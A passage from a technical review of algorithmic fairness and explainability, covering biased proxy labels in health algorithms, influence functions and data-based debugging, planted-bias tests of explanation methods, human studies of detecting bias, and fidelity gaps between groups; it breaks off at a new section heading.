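|---|---|---|
| Average score (percentile) | 52 | 50 |
| Average cost among patients with the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost among patients in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

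Black patients had slightly higher scores on average, and a given score corresponded to roughly the same cost in both groups. Only the last row shows the problem, and computing it requires health data that the algorithm was not trained to predict.

Explanation methods would not have helped much either. For example, a simpler model might predict next year's cost from last year's. If two patients had the same four conditions, but the hospital spent $10,000 on the white patient and $8,200 on the Black patient, feature attribution would assign the whole $1,800 difference to past spending. In a counterfactual test, changing the patient's race would have no effect. Both explanations would be faithful, and past spending is a sensible basis for predicting future spending. A doctor might wonder why the score relied so heavily on past spending, but only if the doctor knew it was supposed to measure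 need.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They warn that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen its objective.

### Retraining with a different label

To test the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The training method was the same and all three excluded race. They then looked at the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

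| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing only the label nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. This is strong evidence that the choice of label caused much of the disparity.

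The study's best-known figure is the estimate in its abstract that remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated this rise by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but it did not come from a retrained model.

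The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the algorithm was trying to predict, which no model could know in advance. It also never added sick white patients from below the cut-off, so 46.5% is probably higher than the share that would result from ranking everyone by illness. The 46.5% figure shows how unequal the original selection was, but 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

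The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then kept the inputs and training process but used a label that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The researchers also checked whether doctors had corrected for the scores' bias when enrolling patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant.

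### Past treatment in the pneumonia data

Sometimes the label is what the developers want to predict, but past decisions have affected it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One program learned readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

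The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that relied on the rule might have sent such patients home, without the care that had kept earlier ones alive.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team decided against using them on patients because, although it knew ways to correct the asthma effect, it could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned.

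Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients, using 46 inputs:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ shows how a pair of inputs acts together. A doctor can look at every curve. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy here.

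Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe the 1990s neural network had learned the chest pain effect too. Nobody noticed because the rule-learning program had not found it.

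The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered normal rates as 0.

The model could show that asthma lowered its predicted risk, but explaining why required knowing how hospitals treated asthma. Withholding intensive care from some patients to test the explanation would be unethical. Fixing the model also takes judgment. Dropping asthma from the inputs and retraining might not work, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are also inputs and could act as proxies for it. An expert can instead delete the asthma curve from the trained model, which leaves the other curves unchanged, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

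Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer presumably wants to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, whereas a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care.

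### Influence functions

An auditor can spot a suspicious input by reading a readable model, but may also want to know which training records produced the pattern. The direct method is to delete a record, retrain and measure the change, but doing this for each of a million records means training a million models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a technique from robust statistics that estimates the change without retraining.

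Let θ be the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let L(z, θ) be the model's error on record z. Training finds the θ with the lowest average error over all n records. Giving one record slightly more weight moves that lowest point, at a rate of

I(z) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) describes how the error on this record changes as the parameters change. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average error curves around its lowest point. The sharper the curve, the less one record can move the parameters. Removing a record changes its weight by −1/n, so the effect on a group gap F is approximately

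ΔF ≈ (1/n) × ∇F(θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where ∇F(θ) describes how the gap changes with the parameters.

Suppose a lender predicts the repayment rate in flagged districts by averaging the outcomes of ten past borrowers, six of whom repaid. The prediction θ is 0.6. If the error is ½(y − θ)², then H is 1, and the gradient for a defaulter (y = 0) is 0.6. The formula estimates that removing one defaulter would raise the prediction by 0.6 / 10, or 6 percentage points. Retraining without that defaulter raises it to 6 / 9, an increase of 6.7 points. If the prediction for other districts is 90%, the gap between them and the flagged districts falls from 30 points to about 23.

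The estimate is much less accurate for a group of records. The formula predicts a rise of 4 × 6 = 24 points if all four defaulters are removed, but everyone left repaid, so the true rise is 40 points. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, developed a correction and found that it brought the estimates closer to the truth for linear models. In this example, the correction divides by the six remaining records instead of the original ten, which gives the right answer (4 × 0.6 / 6 = 0.4, or 40 points).

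Neural networks are harder to analyze this way because their error may not have the single lowest point that the theory assumes, but Koh and Liang found that the estimates could still be informative.

### Finding the records behind a gap

A list of thousands of influential records would be hard to interpret. Gopher, a system that Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021) presented in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, looks for groups of records that share a short description, such as "women aged 45 or over". It measures a group's responsibility for a gap as

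R(S) = [F(θ) − F(θ₋S)] / F(θ)

where θ₋S is the model trained without group S. If the gap falls from 30 points to 12, the group's responsibility is 0.6. The search has three steps:

1. Start with single conditions, such as "female", and discard any that cover less than a chosen share of the data, such as 5%.
2. Combine conditions, and keep a combination only if its estimated responsibility is higher than that of either part.
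3. Rank the groups by responsibility divided by their share of the data, and skip groups that overlap too much with a higher-ranked one.

A logistic regression trained on German credit data favoured older people. Retraining it without women aged 45 or over, who made up 5% of the training records, reduced the gap between older and younger people by 55.2%. The search that found this group took 18 seconds because it estimated the effect of removing each candidate group. Retraining the model for each one would typically have taken over 100 times as long as even the slowest of these estimates.

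Gopher did less well with a small neural network trained on the US census data. Its influence estimates were far too low, and removing the group it ranked highest, 7.9% of the records, reduced the gap between the sexes by only 12%.

Pradhan and colleagues also report that the census data record household income, not individual income, for married people. Because the data include more married men than married women, this makes men appear to earn more. If they are right, this flaw may help explain why several of the earlier studies found that marital status drove the gap.

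Gopher did not list married people, even though removing them, about 47% of the records, eliminated nearly the whole gap. Pradhan and colleagues say the group ranked too low because it was so large, but their own figures suggest it should have ranked first. Its score, the share of the gap removed divided by the share of records removed, would be about 1 / 0.47 = 2.1, compared with 0.110 / 0.063 = 1.7 for the best group on the list. The cause may instead be the influence estimates, which are least reliable for large groups.

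The term "root cause", which Pradhan and colleagues use for any group whose removal narrows the gap, is too strong. In the example of ten borrowers, removing one defaulter narrows the gap from 30 points to about 23 even if every record is correct. In data on 72,548 police stops in New York, Gopher traced a racial gap in predicted frisks to Black people whom officers had frisked and white people whom they had not, which nearly restates the gap. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding the errors in a group may require outside information about where the data came from.

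### Larger models

Retraining a large generative model for every suspect group of records is rarely practical. *GUDA* (2026) studies diffusion models, a type of image generator. It defines a group's influence by comparing the model with one trained without that group. It approximates the second model by unlearning, which adjusts the existing model to remove the group's effect.

An auditor of a language model can first try to identify which stage of training introduced a bias. Developers usually train a model on a large body of text and then post-train it to follow instructions. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) copies internal activations between versions of a model saved before and after post-training to test whether post-training changes how the model produces stereotypes about gender, race and profession.

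Counting examples in the training data takes less work but can mislead. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined speech translation models, which often have to choose between masculine and feminine forms of words such as job titles. The training data contained more masculine forms overall, but none of the models closely followed whichever gender was more common for each term. A developer who balanced the masculine and feminine examples of one job title might therefore see little change in how the model translates it.

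### When accurate records describe an unjust world

*Mapping the Potential of Explainable AI for Fairness Along the AI Lifecycle* (Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes data that misrepresent the world from data that accurately represent something society finds undesirable, such as historical inequality. If the census data record household income as personal income, they misrepresent the world, and anyone with the correct figures could fix them. The hospital's cost records, however, accurately showed that it had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, and they would have been suitable for planning its budget.

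*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* defines historical bias as a misalignment between the world as it is and the values or objectives a model is meant to encode. By that definition, nobody can call an accurate record biased without first saying what the model is for and which values it should follow. Explanations and retraining can measure how much a record affects a gap, but they cannot determine what those values should be.

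In the lender's data, Group 2 earns 5,000 less on average. If employers underpay its members, the income figures are still accurate, and low pay still makes a loan harder to repay. Retraining the model without the records of Group 2's low-paid defaulters would probably reduce the weight on income and narrow the gap, whether or not the pay is fair. A lender that removes those records is deciding who should bear the cost of unequal pay. It should defend that decision openly instead of calling it data cleaning.

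## Testing whether explanations find a known bias

Researchers can't read the correct explanation directly from a large neural network, as they can from the lender's formula, so they test explanation methods by planting a bias in a model. They train one model on data altered to teach it the bias and another on unaltered data, then check whether an explanation method can distinguish the two models.

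### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a biased model that the method reports as clean, and a false alarm is a clean model that it reports as biased. Suppose an auditor trains ten lending models that penalise flagged districts and ten that ignore district. If a method reports bias in eight of the biased models and three of the clean ones, its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is 30%.

The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common biased models are. If 10 of every 100 models in use were biased, this method would flag 8 of them and 27 of the 90 unbiased ones, so only 8 of its 35 alarms, or 23%, would be correct.

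A method's settings alone can cause a false alarm. Suppose a clean lender's score is just 10 × income, and income and district are related only through group. A Shapley value that preserves the correlations between features still attributes about −0.9 points to district for every flagged applicant, although the formula doesn't use district.

An investigator can run a short trial before trusting a method:

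1. Train several models with the suspected bias planted in their data and several without it.
2. Confirm directly, for instance by changing district and rerunning each model, that the biased models use the cue and the clean ones do not.
3. Decide in advance what counts as an alarm, such as a contribution from district of more than 3 points to the group gap.
4. Give the explanations to someone who does not know which models are biased, and count the misses and false alarms.
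5. Repeat the trial with a weaker bias, and with a cue that nobody has described to the reader.
6. Try a simpler test on the same models, such as comparing approval rates, to see whether the explanations add anything.

The error rates apply only to biases that resemble the planted one. A method that always detects bias from a single district flag may still miss bias spread over 20 inputs.

### Planted cues in images

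The best-known trial is in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each biased model's training data, one class of images carried a cue, either a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

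To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model biased if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, and clean if, for every cue, it reassigned fewer than 10%.

They then tested heat maps, concept vectors (TCAV) and influence functions. For heat maps, they used a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. Integrated gradients gave these results for the hospital tag:

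| Heat maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model on tagged images, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Clean model on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Biased model and clean model, both on untagged images | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The heat maps often marked the tag when the model relied on it (top row), but they also marked it when the model ignored it (middle row), and the two rows barely differ for dogs. With plain gradients, the clean dog model's maps were even more similar to the ideal map than the biased model's were (0.76 compared with 0.71). A bright tag on a heat map was therefore weak evidence that the model used it.

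The bottom row represents an investigator who does not know about the tag and has only ordinary images. The similarity of 0.35 is weak on the scale Adebayo and colleagues use, so the maps did differ. The figures therefore do not establish their conclusion that the maps give no warning in this situation. The experiment lacks a comparison between two clean models, which would show how much of the difference comes from randomness in training.

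TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those specific concepts, and it was less prone to false alarms. When they tested only other concepts, its results were similar for the biased and clean models. Influence functions ranked more training images containing the cue near the top for biased models than for clean ones, but only an investigator who already suspected the cue would know to start from a test image that contained it. Neither heat maps nor TCAV reliably detected the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

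Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. They warned some of the participants about possible misleading cues. The median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were:

| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Biased model, no warning | Biased model, warning |
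|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who received both a warning and TCAV explanations rated the biased model below the midpoint. Without a warning, every type of explanation lowered the biased model's rating from 4 to 3, which suggests that people doubted the model somewhat but did not reject it. Showing influential training images lowered the clean model's rating by the same amount, so these images seem to have made people more doubtful in general.

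### A partial reply

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that similarity measures are hard to interpret. On the measure for a known cue, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 and a perfect explanation scored 1.000, so the measure barely distinguishes a useless method from an ideal one.

Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 biased and 100 clean models, then used explanations from 70 of each to train the classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Guessing would give 50%, and noise scored 51%.

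| Explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
| Influential training images | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Concepts extracted from the network | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

The ranges cover three cues: a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. On the 3D shapes, heat maps identified biased models at least 98% of the time even when the image had no cue and belonged to an unrelated class, though a person looking at those maps would see nothing obviously wrong.

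This is good evidence that explanations contain traces of a bias that people cannot see. It does not let an investigator find an unknown bias, because the classifier needed explanations from 70 models that had learned the cue in question. The images were also simple computer-generated shapes. Cardozo and colleagues see the result as a reason to develop methods that can extract this information from explanations.

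### Biased decisions about individuals

A method that detects a biased model may still fail to identify the people the bias affected. Ruggeri, Dethise and Canini (2023), in *On Detecting Biased Predictions with Post-hoc Explanation Methods*, looked for such people in US census data on incomes and German credit records. They trained neural networks on the two datasets and explained the predictions with LIME, SHAP and Anchors. Anchors lists the inputs that most influence a prediction.

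Ruggeri and colleagues first labeled a prediction biased if changing the person's recorded sex reversed it. In the census data, they also swapped "husband" and "wife". They found 386 biased predictions in the census data and 28 in the German data. SHAP values could identify some of these cases, but LIME and Anchors could not. Even with SHAP, the sign of bias in the census data was an unusually large contribution from weekly working hours, which an auditor would have had no reason to look for. They do not report how many cases SHAP missed or wrongly flagged. Changing the recorded sex and rerunning the model is simpler, and it is how they identified the biased predictions.

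They also tried calling a prediction biased if similar people received different predictions. None of the three tools could identify these cases. The test was partly circular because, in most versions, "similar" meant that LIME had given two people's inputs similar weights, so those weights could hardly have distinguished the biased cases from the others.

### Explanations and measured gaps

Instead of planting a bias, a researcher can compare explanations with a gap measured in the model's outputs. Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, did this with random forests that predict high income from census data. They averaged LIME and SHAP contributions for men and women whom the model predicted to have high incomes, then subtracted. They also retrained each model without sex:

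| | US, 1994 | California, 2023 | Louisiana, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in favourable predictions between men and women | 16.5 points | 10.8 points | 25.6 points |
| The same gap after retraining without sex | 15.2 points | 6.4 points | 12.9 points |
| Difference in sex's contribution, LIME | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.216 |
| Difference in sex's contribution, SHAP | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.194 |

Papanikou and colleagues conclude that explanations show similar signs of unfairness where outcomes are unequal. LIME and SHAP agree on the direction of the bias but not on its relative size. LIME ranks the three datasets in the same order as the original outcome gaps, while SHAP gives sex very little weight in the 1994 data, despite a large gap.

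Retraining suggests that SHAP was more accurate about the role of sex itself. Removing sex narrowed the gap by 1.3 points in the 1994 data, 4.4 in California and 12.7 in Louisiana, the same order SHAP gives. In the 1994 data, marital status and family relationship compensated for the missing sex feature, much as Begley and colleagues had found. Three datasets are too few to rank the methods, and the averages come from only 50 to 100 people per group. The study also didn't include an unbiased model, so it could not measure false alarms.

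Averaging the contributions without their plus and minus signs can also hide a bias. When the researchers did this with the 1994 data, sex seemed to matter about equally for men and women. When they kept the signs, LIME showed that sex counted in men's favor and against women.

### Identity words in hate speech detection

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of methods. It tested 16 variants of attribution on five language models that classify online comments as toxic or not. BERT and RoBERTa were trained as classifiers, while Llama 3.2 3B and two sizes of Qwen3 were prompted to classify the comments. The comments came from the Civil Comments and Jigsaw datasets and mentioned people by race, gender or religion.

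The researchers did not plant a bias. They measured each prediction's dependence on identity directly, which gave them an answer to check the explanations against. Their individual unfairness score is

IU(x) = | f(x) − average of f(x′) |

where f is the probability of the class the model predicted for comment x, and each x′ is the same comment with its identity words replaced by those of another group. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims an 80% chance of being toxic. If the figure is 70% with words for Christians and 74% with words for Jews, the average is 72% and the score is 8 points.

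For each explanation, they took the identity word with the largest attribution, ignoring its sign, as the measure of how much the prediction relied on identity. They then correlated this reliance with the unfairness score. For race in Civil Comments, the results included:

| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring signs | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
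| Integrated gradients, length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion hides a word and records how the output changes. Attention uses the weights with which the network combines information from different words. Gradient methods produce a list of numbers, or vector, for each word because the network represents words as vectors. Taking the mean of these numbers lets positive and negative values cancel, but taking the vector's length does not, which probably explains why the versions that use length did better.

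An auditor could not have used fidelity to choose the best method. Wang and colleagues measured fidelity by hiding the words that each method ranked highest and checking how much the prediction changed. On BERT, DecompX did best on this test, scoring 16.1 compared with 4.5 for attention, but its correlation with unfairness was 0.40, compared with 0.62 for attention. The fidelity test covers every word in a comment, but an auditor looking for racial bias needs accurate attributions for the few words about race.

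One test ranked 4,000 Qwen3 4B predictions by the length of the gradient for identity words and flagged the top half. The flagged predictions had an average unfairness score of 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 for the rest, so they accounted for about 98% of the total unfairness.

The model's confidence may explain some of this contrast. When a model is almost certain of its answer, small changes to any word barely affect the probability, so the gradient and the unfairness score both tend to be close to zero. Comparing these results with a ranking by confidence alone would show how much information the identity words add. The flagged half would still be a good place for an auditor to start reading.

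### Language models as judges

Wang and colleagues also asked Qwen3 4B whether stereotypes or biases about race had influenced each of its predictions. It answered yes for only 86 of the 4,000. Those 86 had an average unfairness score of 0.065 points, compared with 2.59 for the others, so the predictions it flagged were mostly ones that did not depend on race.

GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, flagged 399 of the same predictions. These averaged 4.42, compared with 2.35 for those it passed. This is better than chance but misses most of the unfairness. Asking the models to list the five words that most influenced the answer, then checking the list for identity words, also worked less well than the gradient ranking. Both judges are open models from 2025, and stronger models may do better.

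### Choosing and training a fairer model

An employer or website may need to know which of several models is the fairest. Wang and colleagues ranked ordinary and debiased versions of each model by their average reliance on identity words in a sample of 200 or 500 comments. They compared this ranking with one based on the unfairness score in the same sample, and checked both against new comments.

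No explanation method consistently matched the direct test, which ranked the versions perfectly for the three prompted models. The direct test is also faster than some of the explanation methods, such as occlusion, which took about four seconds per comment on Qwen3 4B. But neither the direct test nor the explanations could predict which version would have the smallest gaps between groups in accuracy, false positives or false negatives.

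Reliance scores were more useful as a training signal. The researchers retrained the classifiers with a penalty for relying on identity words. When the penalty used integrated gradients, the gap in BERT's false negative rates between comments about Black and white people fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the gap in false positive rates rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in the version they had selected to minimise it.

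Such training could hide a bias from explanations without removing it, so the researchers repeated the detection test on the retrained BERT models. Attention became much worse at identifying unfair predictions, especially in models trained with a penalty on attention. Occlusion and most of the length-based gradient methods still worked.

### Why the results differ

Wang and colleagues' results look much better than Adebayo and colleagues', but the investigators had different information. In the hate speech study, they knew which words to examine before they ran any explanation. The word list did not have to be complete; for gender, replacing 222 words per group with a handful of pronouns made little difference to detection. But someone still had to suspect gender, just as the participants in the dog study needed a warning about misleading cues.

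The studies also made different comparisons. Wang and colleagues had most success when they compared predictions by the same model, and explanations became unreliable when they compared one model with another. Adebayo and colleagues compared biased models with unbiased ones throughout. A difference between two models' explanations is hard to interpret because training changes the general size and pattern of attributions as well as the model's reliance on a cue. Attribution is therefore more reliable for finding the predictions most worth checking for a suspected bias than for certifying that a model is unbiased.

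### What people notice

A person usually reads the explanation and decides whether the model is fair. There is little evidence on how well this works. Deck and colleagues cite a survey of over 100 publications that found only some of them backed their claims with empirical evidence.

Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, ran a planted-bias test with 40 people. They trained a fair face-recognition model on balanced artificial faces, and two biased models on data in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Participants compared heat maps from the fair model with heat maps from a biased one, in 32 trials each:

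| Faces shown only from the front in the biased model's training data | Chose the fair model | Chose the biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned | 52.8% | 47.2% |
| Light-skinned | 41.9% | 58.1% |

The first result is close to what guessing would produce. In the second pairing, people preferred the biased model by a statistically significant margin (p = .005). That test treats every choice as independent, although each person made many, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. Participants' confidence was not related to whether the model was fair. Heat maps may be a poor tool for this bias, because they cannot show which head positions were missing from the training data.

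Readers detect bias better when they know what to look for. Wang and colleagues showed six people 48 comments about race with highlighted words and asked how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the unfairness score when the highlights came from occlusion without plus and minus signs, and at 0.34 when the signs were included. The correlation was only 0.12 for the method that readers found easiest to interpret. These figures are rough because there were only 48 comments. The study also had no condition without highlights, so it cannot show how much the explanations helped.

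A clear display can help people trust a fair model more than an unfair one. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) combined features of visualisations that people had understood well, then used the new display to explain either a fair or an unfair model. People who saw the fair model perceived less bias (d = −0.33) and had more trust in the model (d = 0.44) than people who saw the unfair one, where d is the difference in standard deviations. These effects are modest. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random person who saw the unfair model would perceive more bias than a random person who saw the fair one only about 59% of the time.

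More information can also make people less alert. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the US bar exam and everyone else will pass. Predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time, so the model's 93.7% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

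They randomly assigned 83 people to three groups, and everyone judged eight candidates after seeing the model's predictions. The first group saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about the model's origin. The second also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this and charts of the candidate's scores and the real exam results of similar candidates. All the added information was correct, but none of it revealed the rule. Showing real results instead of predictions even helped to hide it, because most of the Black men in the data had passed.

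People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for people with the simplest display. On a seven-point scale, people with the simplest display rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9, and both other groups rated it at 4.8. Ratings of gender bias and of bias overall did not differ significantly between the groups.

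In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the simplest display noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out the full rule. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out attributions for race and gender, which could have exposed the rule. Their experiment therefore measures the harm irrelevant detail can do, but it doesn't show how many readers would have caught the bias with a relevant explanation.

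## Unequal, conflicting and inconclusive explanations

An explanation method that reliably detects biases planted in test models can still fail to show whether a particular model is biased. Its explanations may be less accurate for one group than for another, or a second method may contradict them. Explanations of single decisions also cannot answer every question about bias.

### Fidelity gaps between groups

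LIME imitates a model around a single case, while other methods fit one small imitation to all cases. Fidelity can then be measured as the share of cases in which the imitation and the model make the same decision. A fidelity gap is the difference in this share between groups.

Suppose an auditor imitates the invented lender with the rule "approve everyone who earns 40,000 or more". The rule is right about all applicants from unflagged districts. In flagged districts the lender requires 60,000, so the rule is wrong about anyone there who earns at least 40,000 but less than 60,000. If half the flagged applicants in each group fall in that range, the results might be:

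| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of the rule | 95% | 70% |
| Approval rate under the lender's formula | 65% | 40% |
| Approval rate under the rule | 70% | 70% |

Average fidelity is 82.5%, which may sound acceptable, but the fidelity gap is 25 points and the imitation hides the whole gap in approvals. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove the general rule:

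gap in the imitation − gap in the model = mean error in Group 1 − mean error in Group 2

An error here is the imitation's decision minus the model's, with approval counted as 1. In the example, both sides equal −25 points. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so an imitation can also have low fidelity and still reproduce the gap.

Balagopalan and colleagues made one of the first two measurements of fidelity gaps. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets, and explained them with LIME, among other methods. For LIME, the average differences in fidelity between groups were:

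| Prediction and groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 2.4 points | 20.6 points |
| Passing the bar exam, five racial groups | 1.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Reoffending, two racial groups | 0.3 points | 2.4 points |

The group that gets less accurate explanations is not always the one that might be expected. In the income data, it was men. Fidelity for the worse-explained sex was 6.9 points below the average, a third of the gap between the sexes, so that sex must have made up about two thirds of the people, as men did.

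SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used every input, but only because its contributions always add up to the model's output. The lack of a gap does not prove that SHAP divided the output correctly among the inputs. When the researchers limited the explanations to fewer inputs, as reports for readers often do, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME.

In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) made the other early measurement of unequal explanation quality. They imagine a diagnostic model that relies on an irrelevant cue, such as the hospital's name. If its explanations show this cue for men but show fever and heart rate for women, doctors will distrust the model's bad advice only when the patient is a man.

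One study compared six explanation methods on three datasets. One of its tests adds noise to all the inputs except the five that an explanation ranks highest. If the prediction changes a lot, the explanation has missed something important. The size of this change differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 comparisons, and seven of those 11 involved neural networks. Across all the study's measures, including the stability and simplicity of the explanations, 30 of 162 comparisons (18.5%) were significant, while chance alone would produce about eight. The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest because each comparison used five random splits of the same data.

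### Gender gaps in explanations of language models

In *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues tested six attribution methods on five small language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Much of their data consisted of sentence pairs that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". They scored the explanations on seven measures, such as how far the model's confidence fell after they removed the highest-ranked words. Scores differed significantly between male and female sentences in 72.4% of 5,040 runs, and in 54.8% the difference was at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally a small effect.

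They also trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on the paired sentences alone, to rule out bias from earlier training. More than 80% of these runs still had a significant gap. They concluded that the explanation methods contribute to the gaps.

The experiment does not fully separate the effects of the methods from those of the models, because the task in these runs was to identify the gender in the sentence. A model could do this perfectly by looking for female words and answering "male" if it found none. Deleting "she" would then change its answer but deleting "he" would not, so even an ideal explanation would score differently for the two genders. Dhaini and colleagues note that different methods often favoured the same gender on a given model, which suggests that the model largely determined the direction of the gap.

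### What produces the gaps

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for causes by simulating 20,000 people and changing one property of the data at a time. They explained each model with LIME. The largest fidelity gaps, all with neural networks, were:

| Property of the data | Largest fidelity gap |
|---|---|
| An input relates to the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 points |
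| The training data omit part of one group's range on an input | 4.5 points |
| One group makes up a small share of the training data | 1.6 points |
| The model lacks an input that affects the outcome | 1.6 points |

Collecting more records from a small group may do little to improve the explanations for that group if the groups follow different patterns. This is probably because a neural network can learn a complicated rule that fits both patterns, and LIME's straight line then approximates that rule poorly for one group.

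Gaps between groups were generally smaller when the model's use of group membership matched its actual role in producing the outcomes. Leaving membership out reduced the gaps when it had no direct effect on the outcome, but including it reduced them when it changed the effect of another input. Deleting a protected attribute can therefore make explanations less equal and also fail to remove the bias.

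Balagopalan and colleagues tried to repair the explanations by refitting LIME's imitation with more weight on the cases it had got wrong. This narrowed the fidelity gaps between groups for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but gaps of 1 to 2 points often remained. Balancing the groups before fitting a small decision tree did not reliably help. An auditor should therefore measure fidelity in each group before relying on an explanation, and report the lowest figure alongside the average.

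### When methods disagree

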